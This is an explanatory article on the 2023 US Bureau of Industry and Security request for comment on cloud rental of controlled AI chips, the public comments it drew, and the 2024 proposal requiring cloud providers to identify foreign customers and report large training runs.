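# The 2023 BIS request for comment on cloud access to AI training compute

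## Why renting a controlled chip fell outside US export rules

In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public what it should do about customers who use advanced AI chips over the internet instead of buying them. BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). It included the question in a rule that tightened existing controls on AI chips for China. Those controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips, but they could still lawfully rent the chips in somebody else's data center.

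BIS controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology and give each sensitive item a classification number. Whether a seller needs a license depends on that number, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. A small part of the EAR also restricts what American people and companies may do, even when the goods involved are outside the regulations.

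### What the chip controls covered

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment for China. A year later, BIS explained that it wanted to keep China from using them to modernize its military and extend its surveillance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Advanced chips train large AI models, and BIS feared that those models would help China design weapons and speed up its military planning and logistics. BIS restricted sales to civilian buyers too, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which puts commercial technology at the service of the armed forces, made it hard to tell which purchases would stay civilian.

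The main classification, 3A090, covers the chips themselves, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. Entries ending in ".z" cover equipment that performs at the same level but belongs under another heading, such as encryption hardware. In the 2022 version, a chip fell under 3A090 only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which heise online's *Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips from Google and Microsoft* describes as the barred A100 and H100 with the link between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second.

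The October 2023 rule, in force from 17 November of that year, replaced the old test with one built on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The formula doubles this rate because the industry counts each such calculation as two operations. A chip that performs 150 trillion of these calculations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16, or 4,800. If it runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, its TPP is still 4,800, so a maker gains nothing by quoting the speed for shorter numbers.

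A chip falls into the strictest category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also qualifies if its "performance density", or TPP relative to chip size, is at least 5.92. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from wiring together many smaller chips instead. Weaker data-center chips fall into 3A090.b, and sellers may ship them to China after notifying BIS, provided BIS does not object.

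### Why a rental was not an export

US export rules apply when someone exports an item from the United States, reexports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. They also cover many chips made abroad, because BIS claims jurisdiction over foreign products that depend on certain US technology or software. But when a customer rents raw computing power over the internet, known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the chip stays with the provider. The customer only sends in data and a program and gets the results back.

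BIS had taken this view since 2009 in advisory opinions, which are letters telling a company how the rules apply to the facts it describes. On 13 January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered a company that had asked about cloud computing and its forerunner, "grid" computing. It concluded that providing computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, since the provider ships or transmits no commodity, software or technology to the user. A provider who sent the customer controlled software for reaching the machines, or unpublished manuals on how to use them, would still be exporting those things. But the provider had no duty to ask about the customer's nationality.

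The company had also asked whether it became the exporter of whatever data its customers produced. BIS said no, because the benefit of sending the results abroad goes to the customer. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) took this to mean that BIS had put the burden of compliance on the user of cloud services, not the provider. But BIS also wrote that a foreign user, though the "principal party in interest", cannot be the exporter, because an exporter must be in the United States. A rental to a customer abroad could therefore have no exporter.

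In the 2009 letter, BIS also considered a rule that did restrict remote use. Certain computers could be exported without an individual license only if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had no access to them, in person or over a network. BIS concluded that this condition did not apply to a cloud that spreads work across many machines, because nobody could tell which machine a given user was on. That reasoning fits the shared computing of 2009 better than AI training, where a customer may occupy a known block of chips for weeks.

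Two later opinions extended the approach. The first, which BIS lists under 11 January 2011 as *Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports*, dealt with foreign staff at cloud companies. A "deemed export" is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. BIS reasoned that because a cloud provider is not an exporter, it does not make a deemed export when a foreign administrator monitors customers' data. The lawyer Clif Burns objected in *Once More Unto the Breach* (Export Law Blog, 2011) that the word "deemed" is there to cover people who give a foreigner access to controlled technology without exporting anything. The second, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (13 November 2014), concerned foreign customers who run a program on a US server without downloading it. BIS again found no export of the software, even where the user was a foreign government.

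These letters have limited legal weight. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might bring different obligations, and none of the three letters concerned AI training. Still, BIS did not retreat from them when a commenter on the October 2022 controls raised the issue. The commenter pointed out that Chinese users could move their computing to machines in other countries, possibly including the United States, and asked what BIS intended in light of the 2009 and 2011 opinions. BIS replied in the October 2023 rule that it shared the concern and was still considering a regulatory response, which suggests it did not think the existing rules already covered the practice.

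BIS's response to a comment about repairs, elsewhere in the same rule, supports the same reading. Another commenter argued that sending a machine to a repair shop in the same country should not count as a transfer. BIS disagreed, because the shop receives the machine, but said there is no transfer if the repairer comes to the owner's premises and the owner keeps possession and control. BIS did not mention clouds here, but a provider who keeps the chips in its own building and lets a customer log in looks much more like the owner with a visiting repairer.

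### The exception for "US persons"

One part of the EAR could reach a cloud service despite all this. Section 744.6 restricts the conduct of "US persons": American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organized under US law, and anyone in the United States. In the version that followed the October 2023 rule, BIS barred them from giving unlicensed "support" to a short list of activities:

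- nuclear explosive devices, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons, with exemptions for some countries
- whole plants for making the ingredients of chemical weapons
- military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries

The list follows the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to BIS's January 2021 summary, the act directs the President to control Americans' activities connected with these kinds of weapons and with foreign military intelligence services.

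"Support" broadly includes performing any contract or service that a person knows may assist or benefit one of the listed activities, and renting out computing power is a service. In 2009, when the wording was narrower and covered services that "directly assist" weapons programs, BIS said that cloud computing was not subject to the EAR as an export but was still subject to section 744.6. In practice, the knowledge requirement narrows the provision. Under the EAR, knowledge means being certain or nearly certain of a fact, or being aware of a high probability that it is true. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 had explained that a cloud provider cannot see what its customers are running. Such a provider, with no duty to ask, will seldom know that a customer is designing missiles.

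Training a large AI model was not on the list of activities for which Americans needed a license. In October 2022, BIS had added activities connected with advanced chip factories in China, so that Americans needed a license to deliver or service equipment there, but it added nothing comparable for computing. The commenter who raised the cloud problem also noted that the US-person control for chip fabrication had no parallel for supercomputers.

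The section applies even less to foreign providers. A cloud company organized and operating in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates is not a US person, so the section does not cover it if it employs no Americans. If it does employ Americans, BIS wrote in October 2023 that the restriction binds the American employee but not the foreign employer, unless the employer knew both that the employee was a US person and that the employee was breaking the rule.

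### What the October 2023 rule closed

By then BIS had seen what it called credible public reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers outside China. In response, from 17 November 2023 it required a license to supply controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China). BIS said the rule was aimed at Chinese-owned cloud providers operating outside China, because Chinese companies might otherwise set up cloud servers abroad and keep training their models on them.

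Suppose a Beijing company wants a thousand data-center chips with a TPP above 4,800 to train a language model.

If a company orders controlled chips for a data center in Beijing, the seller has needed a license since October 2022. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, so the sale will very likely fail.

Before 17 November 2023, a seller could supply controlled chips to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary without a license if the chips were to stay in a data center in Singapore. The 2022 license requirement applied only if the chips were going to China or Macau. Since that date, the same sale has required a license if the seller knows who the parent is, and a presumption of denial applies because the parent is based in China.

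If the Beijing company instead rents the thousand chips from an American or Singaporean cloud company with a data center in Singapore, nobody needs a license before or after that date. The cloud company can buy the chips without one because neither it nor its parent is Chinese, and Singapore is not among the countries where the chips require one. Nobody exports anything when the Beijing company logs in. Section 744.6 does not apply either, unless a US person involved knows of a link to weapons or military intelligence. The chips and the model could be identical to those in the subsidiary's data center, with only the owner of the hardware being different.

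The headquarters test depends on who receives the chip. It hindered Chinese-owned clouds abroad but left their non-Chinese competitors free to serve the same Chinese customers.

### What was known about rentals in 2023

The best-known evidence came from the Financial Times in March 2023. Two staff members of iFlytek, a state-backed voice-recognition company that Washington had blacklisted in 2019, said it was renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*. *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, used iFlytek as a case study and observed that a long-term rental lets a company train its systems much as if it owned the chips. The newspaper also described an unnamed US company that offered Chinese firms A100s through the cloud. The company's lawyers believed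 the export controls did not limit cloud computing. ForkLog, a technology news site, reported that an export-control expert in Washington agreed, except for work on weapons of mass destruction.

Some of the rented chips were already in China. One provider in the story, AI-Galaxy, was based in Shanghai and had bought its chips before the ban. It charged $10 an hour for eight A100s. ForkLog also reports that state-backed computing centers in China accumulated Nvidia chips and rented them to blacklisted companies. A rule on remote access to data centers abroad would not affect chips already inside China.

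Clearer evidence that the large American cloud companies were renting out chips offshore came after the October 2023 rule. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that both companies were offering Chinese customers, including start-ups, the use of Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. In August 2024, Reuters published a review of Chinese tender documents (SiliconANGLE, *Chinese organizations use public cloud to access restricted AI chips*, 2024). According to Verdict, the review found that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted US technology or cloud services in the preceding year, and that four of them named Amazon Web Services, which they reached through Chinese intermediaries. One was Shenzhen University, which paid 199,804 yuan (about $28,000) to use A100 and H100 chips, an amount on the scale of a research group's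 budget and far less than it costs to train a leading model.

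## What BIS asked in October 2023 and what commenters answered

BIS listed its questions in Section D of the October 2023 rule, between the explanation of the new controls and their legal text. Unlike the controls, the questions were not legally binding. Cloud companies could keep renting controlled chips to the same customers on the same terms, and the request gave them no new duty to check or report those customers.

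### One question with two aims

In its reply to the commenter who had raised cloud rentals after the 2022 controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China might use IaaS to undermine those controls, and it referred readers to question 1 of Section D. The commenter had also warned that unless other governments adopted the same control, even US partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, could give China cloud access to their supercomputers. BIS did not respond to that warning.

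In question 1, BIS asked about any customer who uses an IaaS provider to develop "large dual-use AI foundation models with potential capabilities of concern", or who intends to. The question did not mention China. BIS suggested that such models might be identified by thresholds for parameter count (the number of adjustable values in the model), training compute (the total computation used in training) or the amount of training data. It asked what further regulation the concern might justify, whether providers could feasibly comply, how a provider would recognize that a customer was developing such a model, and what would address the concern with the least change to providers' business. It offered no draft rule and no figure for any threshold. The one remedy it named, earlier in the document, was a "know your customer" (KYC) requirement, under which a provider must establish who its customer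 is.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET 2024) separated the two aims. It treated keeping Chinese entities away from controlled chips as a narrow goal that fitted the existing export controls, and detecting when anyone trains a large and possibly dangerous model as a much broader one, closer to general AI policy. The two aims call for different rules, because a provider has to know who is renting, even for small jobs, to refuse Chinese customers, but has to know the size of every customer's job to detect large training runs.

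BIS first set a deadline of 18 December 2023 for comments. A few days before that date, it extended the deadline to 17 January 2024 to give commenters more time and let them benefit from its public outreach, according to the Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. On 30 October 2023, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which told the Commerce Department to propose requiring US cloud providers to report foreigners who train large models. Many commenters therefore wrote about question 1 knowing that the government had already begun to address half of it through the order.

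### Whether to refuse Chinese customers

CSET advised BIS not to restrict what US cloud providers rent to Chinese entities. It was most worried about Chinese-owned data centers abroad, because Chinese companies would be more willing to trust them with their data and Chinese regulators might treat the data transfers more leniently. The headquarters test in the October 2023 rule had already addressed those data centers. CSET expected restricting the remaining routes to do more harm than good.

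Its main argument was that if BIS restricted US cloud companies, Chinese customers would rent the same chips from foreign competitors. BIS could regulate cloud services only through the provisions on US persons, so a foreign cloud company could lawfully keep selling to China by taking its American staff off the China sales team. Microsoft, Amazon and Google held roughly two-thirds of the cloud market in early 2023, so US companies would bear most of the loss. Nvidia's H100 chips could be sent to India without a license, and CSET gave the example of the Indian company Yotta, which had ordered 16,000 of them for delivery by July 2024 and planned to order as many again by March 2025.

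Industry groups made much the same case. The US-China Business Council (USCBC), which represents more than 270 American companies, feared that new controls would undermine trust in American clouds worldwide, and said some of its technology members had already lost sales because customers expected export controls that never came. It asked BIS for a formal impact assessment, coordination with allies, and a chance to comment before any cloud rule took effect. SIIA, in its *Comment of the Software & Information Industry Association to interim final rule* (2024), insisted that any restriction apply equally to US and foreign providers, which BIS could not have achieved with a control on US persons alone.

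However, the foreign clouds in this argument ran on American chips. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, noted that the US government could in some cases secure compliance by threatening to withhold chip exports, although they thought goodwill would work better. A company like Yotta could ignore a rule on US persons more easily than a condition attached to its next 16,000 chips. CSET's argument is therefore strong against the legal tool BIS already had, but weaker against a rule that would tie cloud access to chip sales.

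CSET also expected a restriction to help Chinese chipmakers. Developers who could no longer rent Nvidia chips would have to use Chinese ones, and the larger user base would help Chinese designers gain experience and improve the software around their chips. Such software had been a large part of the American companies' success. The same objection applies to the ban on selling chips to China, but BIS had just tightened that ban anyway. A restriction on rentals would add to the demand for Chinese chips only what Chinese developers were meeting through foreign clouds, which CSET believed was small.

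Its last objection was that the US government would know less about Chinese AI work. When Chinese developers train on American clouds, the American providers can see who rents how much, but they had no general duty to report this to the government. CSET itself suggested that providers could report how much Chinese users were using controlled chips, which would help officials judge China's progress. The objection therefore supports a reporting requirement better than it supports the rules as they stood in January 2024.

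In case BIS decided to act anyway, CSET described two designs, which BIS could adopt separately or together. Both would extend the controls on US persons:

- Country-wide: no user in China could reach controlled chips through a cloud outside China.
- By end user: no organization on the Entity List (BIS's list of foreign parties that need a license to receive US goods), and no designated military end user, could reach any chip, controlled or not, through a cloud outside China.

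Under the country-wide design, an American cloud would have to turn away the Beijing company that wants to rent a thousand controlled chips in Singapore. Under the other design, it could serve the company unless the company was on a list, as the voice-recognition firm iFlytek was. A Singaporean cloud with no Americans involved could serve the company under either design. The wording "in China" leaves another gap, because a Chinese company might order through an office abroad. CSET warned that customers could disguise their location or identity, so either design would work only as well as the providers' checks on customers.

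Other commenters were more willing to accept restrictions on named organizations. BSA (2023), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, urged BIS to reaffirm its old advisory opinions on cloud computing and strongly opposed a country-wide ban. It said controls might be justified for listed entities and military end users who use advanced chips for military purposes, provided BIS named them. SIIA also wanted an exhaustive public list if BIS restricted anyone. Providers can easily check a list, but it covers only the organizations the government already knows about, and BSA noted that their subsidiaries would raise a further question.

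Heim and Egan, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI and Harvard, favored new controls more clearly than the trade groups did. They wanted BIS to stop US clouds from supplying large amounts of computing power to companies on the Entity List, using a KYC scheme they had proposed in a paper that October (Egan and Heim 2023). But they advised against a ban on all of China. They argued that the government could afford to wait until models showed a serious danger, because a provider can cut off a rental at any time, whereas an exported chip is beyond reach. They also thought American developers would probably build the next generation of models first, so Washington would learn of the risks from their safety tests. The plan's weakness is that a customer who loses access keeps any model it has already trained.

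### How small the problem was

CSET judged that few Chinese entities were seeking controlled chips through US clouds, and that the problem would stay small only while the chips available in China remained close in performance to those available elsewhere. CSET's earlier article, *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, had also warned that renting abroad could become common if the gap grew significantly.

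That condition was already weakening when CSET filed its comment. In the document where it asked about the cloud, BIS had also cut off sales to China of Nvidia's A800 and H800, the slowed-down chips that companies there could buy until then. CSET also expected the gap to widen as American chips improved, making training abroad cheaper and faster than training in China. By CSET's own reasoning, the case for leaving rentals alone would probably weaken over time.

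The evidence that the problem was small was also weak. CSET found little public data on developers in China using foreign clouds to train leading models. But providers did not have to collect or publish such data, so little of it would have surfaced even if the practice were common. Reuters did not publish its review of Chinese tenders until August 2024, seven months after CSET's comment.

CSET had reasons beyond the lack of data. China's Data Security Law requires a security review before a company sends "important data" abroad, and Chinese ministries were still defining that term. Organizations doing military work would also hesitate to put their data on an American company's machines. These obstacles matter least for a commercial developer training a general language model, the kind of project BIS had described. CSET thought Chinese regulators might approve a transfer that served the country's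 AI ambitions and contained no military secrets.

CSET measured the scale of the problem by the number of Chinese entities seeking access, but that count could understate it. One Chinese company renting tens of thousands of chips could matter more than a hundred universities renting eight each. According to Heim and Egan, fewer than a dozen actors in the world were then training the largest models.

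CSET conceded that both the costs and the benefits of a control would be low as long as the problem was small, and took this as a reason to hold off. One could as easily conclude that early 2024 was the least disruptive time to act, before Chinese developers and American cloud providers came to depend on each other.

### Whether a provider can recognize a large training run

On the second aim, commenters disagreed about what a cloud provider can see. SIIA wrote that providers have no access to customers' workloads, that customers' content is encrypted, and that customers regard their training data and methods as trade secrets. SIIA argued that if BIS wanted details of a model, it should ask the customer.

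Heim and Egan replied in effect that a provider doesn't need those details. It bills by the chip-hour and knows which chips it has rented out, so it can calculate the most computing a customer could have done. They supported a threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure in the executive order. By their calculation, a training run of that size would take about 48,000 H100s running for 60 days at 40% of peak speed, with each chip performing about 2 × 10^21 operations. That is about 70 million chip-hours, or $350 million at $5 an hour. A provider would be very unlikely to overlook such an order, especially as customers at the time usually had to negotiate for anything above 512 chips.

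A provider cannot tell from the bill whether the customer spent all that computing on one model, or whether it was training a model or only running one for its users. Heim and Egan suggested looking at network traffic for clues. During training, a large block of closely linked chips exchanges data constantly but sends little traffic outside. A model serving users sends a steady stream of short answers to many addresses, and the traffic dips when those users are asleep. A provider could observe these patterns without reading the customer's code or data.

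Both sides can be right, because the three measures BIS had suggested are not equally visible to a cloud provider. The parameter count and the amount of training data are hidden from it, as SIIA said, but the training compute is largely visible. CSET also concluded that a compute threshold was imperfect but probably the best way available to identify large models.

CSET had doubts about where to set the compute threshold and how developers might stay below it. A low threshold would flag more models than officials could review, while a high one would miss smaller models that were still dangerous. Developers kept finding ways to train with less computing. They could also split a training run across several data centers, and perhaps several providers, so that no single company saw a total above the threshold.

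Heim and Egan proposed that providers compare their lists of customers close to the threshold, to detect developers who split a training run between providers to stay below it. They could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows two parties which entries their lists have in common and nothing else. Providers would also have to identify the real owners behind each customer, to catch shell companies. This could work among US providers, but it would still miss a developer who placed part of the run with a foreign cloud outside the scheme.

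Even a perfectly enforced threshold would do little to further BIS's aim concerning China. At Heim and Egan's rates, the Beijing company with a thousand H100s would need about eight years to reach 10^26 operations. Some models that worried BIS are also far smaller. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), by experts at a Washington think tank, estimated that a leading general model needs thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips, but that specialized models that write code or predict protein sequences need only tens to hundreds. Heim and Egan suggested that Commerce collect figures every six months on how much computing US clouds were supplying to each region. Those figures would show a surge in Chinese rentals below the threshold, but not what the customers were doing with them.

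Chaudhry and Klein (2024) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Their comment, *FLI Response to BIS*, asked for explicit authority to change the thresholds, probably downward. They argued that better algorithms, or a smaller but more hazardous set of training data, can make a model more dangerous at the same training compute.

BIS could find a large model and still not know whether it had "capabilities of concern". CSET knew of no standard definition of the phrase and noted that such capabilities may appear only after several rounds of training or in later testing. It suggested that BIS might treat all large models alike and base its response on who the developer was, worrying more about a Chinese company than a British one. BIS could start by requiring providers only to notify it, and adjust the threshold as it learned.

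SIIA's complaint about duplication is the most persuasive here. The executive order already provided for reports on large training runs, and a second scheme under the EAR could have imposed conflicting duties on the same companies. But the order did not require providers to refuse Chinese customers, so it left the other half of BIS's problem unsolved.

### Limits built into the chips

In question 2, BIS asked for hardware safeguards that would prevent buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train dual-use foundation models. Products with such safeguards could then be exempt from classifications 3A090 and 4A090, and China could buy them for smaller training jobs.

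BIS gave the example of a product with up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data freely with one another, but could communicate with anything outside the group at no more than 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Nvidia's slowed-down H800, by comparison, exchanged data with neighboring chips at 400 gigabytes per second. Each device would use a cryptographic signature to prove that it belonged to the group, and a tamperproof component would hold the secret keys so that an owner could not simply add more chips. At the rates Heim and Egan assumed, 256 H100s would need about 31 years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS asked for specific designs that would be hard to circumvent, along with their cost, time to market and likely demand.

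The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) skipped question 1 but warned in its answer to this question that foreign buyers would avoid American chips with such features, for fear that the US government could monitor or surveil their use. It also thought it highly unlikely that anyone could track semiconductors this way when the industry ships over a trillion a year. The tracking objection doesn't apply to BIS's example, which was a cap on the connections of a small class of expensive chips and involved no tracking. The concern about surveillance is harder to dismiss, because a buyer may distrust a locked component whatever its maker promises.

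Chaudhry and Klein welcomed the idea and said that leading chips already had some of the necessary parts, including the H100's "secure enclave", which shuts off chosen sections of memory. With the company Mithril Security, their institute had built a demonstration in which a model's owner lends it to a borrower, who can run it on their own machines but cannot copy it. The owner can measure the model's use and switch it off. They acknowledged that the prototype, which ran on ordinary Intel processors, was too slow to deploy and still needed protection against some hardware attacks. It also protects only a finished model and does not stop anyone from linking chips together to train a new one, which was the problem BIS had posed. They said that hardware requiring remote approval to join a large cluster could be explored later, but gave no figures for its cost or timing.

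## The 2024 proposal to make cloud providers identify foreign customers

The US effort to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers began as a response to hacking rather than as a control on chips. Foreign hackers were renting servers from American providers, launching attacks from them, and moving to new servers before investigators could identify them. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump issued Executive Order 13984. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and it allowed Commerce to restrict accounts linked to hacking. The order relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency.

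Commerce asked for early comments in September 2021 and received 21. BIS sent a draft proposal to the White House for review on 16 August 2023, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News. That was two months before it asked the public about cloud access to AI chips.

On 30 October 2023, President Biden added AI training to this work through Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). He gave Commerce 90 days to propose requiring reports on foreigners who train large models, limited to models that could help with hacking or other malicious cyber activity. Commerce also had to propose that foreign companies reselling American cloud services verify their own customers. Biden based both instructions on the existing national emergency over hacking. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January 2024,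 combined the two orders' requirements in one proposed rule.

### Which providers the proposal covered

The proposal applied to any US person who offered infrastructure as a service. US persons included companies organized under American law, their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. BIS defined the service broadly to cover the many products hackers can use, including free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks. American resellers also counted as providers.

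The proposal did not cover foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies. Commenters had argued in 2021 that covering them would exceed Trump's order, and BIS agreed. The proposal covered foreign resellers only indirectly. An American provider would have to make sure each reseller ran its own identity checks, and would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed its failings.

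If the Beijing company rented its thousand chips in Singapore directly from an American provider, the provider would have to identify it. If it went through an intermediary, as some Chinese customers of Amazon Web Services did, the intermediary would have to identify it. But a Singaporean cloud company using its own chips would not have to. An American company's Singapore subsidiary apparently would not have to either, unless it was reselling its parent's service.

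### What providers had to collect and certify

Each provider needed a written "customer identification program". It first had to establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, in which case the remaining requirements did not apply. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, part of an online collection of AI laws and policies, a provider had to obtain at least the following from a foreign customer:

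- name, address and the places from which it would use the service
- for a company, the jurisdiction where it was organized and the names of its beneficial owners
- means and source of payment
- email address and telephone contact
- internet addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access

The provider then had to verify the customer's identity before opening the account, using documents, other methods or both. It could adapt its checks to the risk, as long as they gave it a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It also needed procedures for restricting or closing the accounts of customers it could not verify, and had to keep its records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account.

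The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who held at least 25% of the customer or exercised "substantial control" over it. The test in the chip rules is instead based on where a company is headquartered. A provider could therefore record the people behind a Singapore subsidiary without recording that its parent was based in Beijing, although those names might help an investigator find the parent.

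The proposal would require providers to certify their customer identification programs every year, describe how they verified customers and detected large training runs, list their foreign resellers, and report how many foreign accounts remained unverified. Providers would not have to send Commerce their customer files routinely, but Commerce could demand a copy of the written program within ten days or request an audit. It could also exempt a provider that ran an approved anti-abuse program, though the exemption would not cover reports on AI training.

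### When a provider had to report a training run

A provider had 15 calendar days to report a transaction that "results or could result" in a foreign person training a large AI model of the kind Biden's order described. The period ran from the transaction or from when the provider knew of it. A foreign reseller had the same 15 days to report to its American provider, which had to file the report with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. "Knowledge" had the same meaning as in the EAR, so a provider could not avoid the duty by deliberately ignoring signs of such a transaction.

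BIS gave examples that went beyond an ordinary rental. An American company that invested in a foreign start-up partly by giving it cloud credits would have to report if it had reason to believe the start-up would use them to train such a model. A training run could also become reportable after it had begun, if changes in the training or new findings about the model brought it within the definition.

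The report had to identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip. A provider could get much of this from its own records. But the report also had to describe how the trained model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) would be protected, and list any security breaches in the previous four years that had exposed weights or source code. Providers would often have to get those details from the customer, which partly supports SIIA's earlier complaint that the government should ask customers directly.

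### The missing number in the definition

BIS defined a "large AI model" as one that had the technical features of a dual-use foundation model, or other "technical parameters of concern", and could help with activities such as finding software vulnerabilities or spreading disinformation. The definition set no minimum size. BIS planned to publish the exact technical conditions later, in interpretive rules that it could update as AI advanced, and mentioned a training-compute threshold as one possibility. Providers therefore had to comment on the duty without knowing how many customers it would affect.

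The threshold of 10^26 operations came from Executive Order 14110, where it applied only until Commerce set its own conditions. A model met the order's test only if it was also trained on a cluster in a single data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second.

Heim and Egan's figures imply that an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at peak, so a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them to meet the second test. Their example of a 10^26-operation run, which uses 48,000 H100s for 60 days, would have met the first test but not the second. A developer who split a run between data centers could also have avoided a report.

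The order set up a separate reporting scheme under the Defense Production Act for companies developing models themselves. Under that scheme, using 10^26 operations to train a model was enough to require reporting, without the cluster test. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations, and about 50 H100s could reach that in two months at Heim and Egan's rates. The interim test for foreign cloud customers had no lower threshold for these models.

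### When Commerce could block an account

Most of the proposal let providers keep serving foreign customers once they had identified them. The exceptions were two "special measures", which let the Commerce Secretary prohibit or set conditions on accounts held by people in a particular foreign jurisdiction, or on accounts held by or for particular foreign persons. To use the first measure, the Secretary had to find that significant numbers of people in the jurisdiction were using American cloud services for hacking or selling them to hackers. The second required a finding about the foreign person's own conduct.

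Before imposing a special measure, the Secretary had to consult other departments and consider the harm to American providers and legitimate business. A measure could last 365 days unless the Secretary extended it, and providers had at least 180 days to comply. These terms suit a dispute with a country that tolerates hackers better than they suit stopping a training run, which might finish before the measure took effect. The Secretary also could not impose a measure simply because a customer was Chinese or was renting controlled chips.

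### How the proposal compares with the 2023 request

| | October 2023 request | January 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Export controls under the EAR | IEEPA and the two executive orders |
| Customers | Anyone using an IaaS provider to develop a large dual-use model | Foreign customers of US providers and their foreign resellers |
| Remedy | Left open, with KYC as one possibility | Identification and reporting, with bans only in response to hacking |
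| Trigger | Development of a large dual-use model | Opening an account for identification; training a large model for reports |

BIS issued both documents, but it placed the 2024 proposal outside the EAR, in the federal regulations on the security of information technology supply chains. This gave BIS a broader basis for regulating cloud services than the EAR's short list of restricted activities. BIS could require a provider to check its customers without treating a rental as an export or showing that an American was supporting a weapons program.

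The 2024 proposal appeared three months after the October 2023 chip rule, so the rule could not cite it. In the preamble, BIS traced the proposal to the two executive orders and the 2021 request for comments, not to the chip rule. Work on the identity checks was already under way when BIS asked question 1, so they cannot have begun as an answer to it. The reports on AI training address the same concern as question 1, but BIS attributed them to Biden's order, and the closeness of the dates does not show that the question prompted them.

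### The case for customer checks and the objections

The research case for KYC at cloud companies rested on the danger of advanced AI models more than on hacking. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued that computing power gives governments a practical point at which to oversee AI development. Their scheme had four parts:

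- a compute threshold that the government would adjust over time
- clear duties for providers to keep records and report high-risk customers
- enough government expertise to design the scheme with industry and enforce it
- work with other countries to align their rules

Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that would spare developers who were not working on the most advanced models. BIS's requirement to report training runs came close to this, but its identity checks applied even to a foreigner renting one small server. Such broad checks make sense for catching hackers, who need little computing power, but they are an inefficient way to find the few customers able to train a leading model.

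BIS estimated the annualized cost of compliance at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide because BIS did not know how many companies resell cloud services. Its low estimate assumed 25 affected companies, and its high estimate added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which probably sell no cloud computing. Neither figure included the cost to foreign resellers or the revenue American companies would lose if customers left, although commenters had warned in 2021 that special measures could drive customers to foreign clouds.

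Some of the 2021 commenters also thought that skilled hackers would get around identity checks. This objection is stronger against checks on small accounts than against reports on large training runs, because it is harder for a customer to keep up a false name while negotiating for thousands of chips. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, supported the goal of stopping foreign hackers in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but predicted that the proposed methods would be ineffective.

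Some commenters in 2021 had asked BIS to keep the checks consistent with European and Californian data-protection law. Others wanted police to have easier access to records that the European rules had made harder to obtain. BIS replied that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. It decided that collecting national identification numbers would be too burdensome, but it still wanted providers to record the time and IP address of every access by a foreign customer. Those records could reveal much more about a person's habits than an identification number.

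In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, CSET researchers Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks despite their limitations, but urged BIS to delay the monitoring of AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. Egan and Heim also wanted international alignment, but as one part of the scheme rather than a condition for starting it. The disagreement matters most for customers with something to hide, because a developer who objects to being reported can move to a foreign cloud. Those who stay with American providers may be of less interest to the government. Even so, reports from American clouds alone would have given officials more information than they had at the time.

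### What became of the proposal

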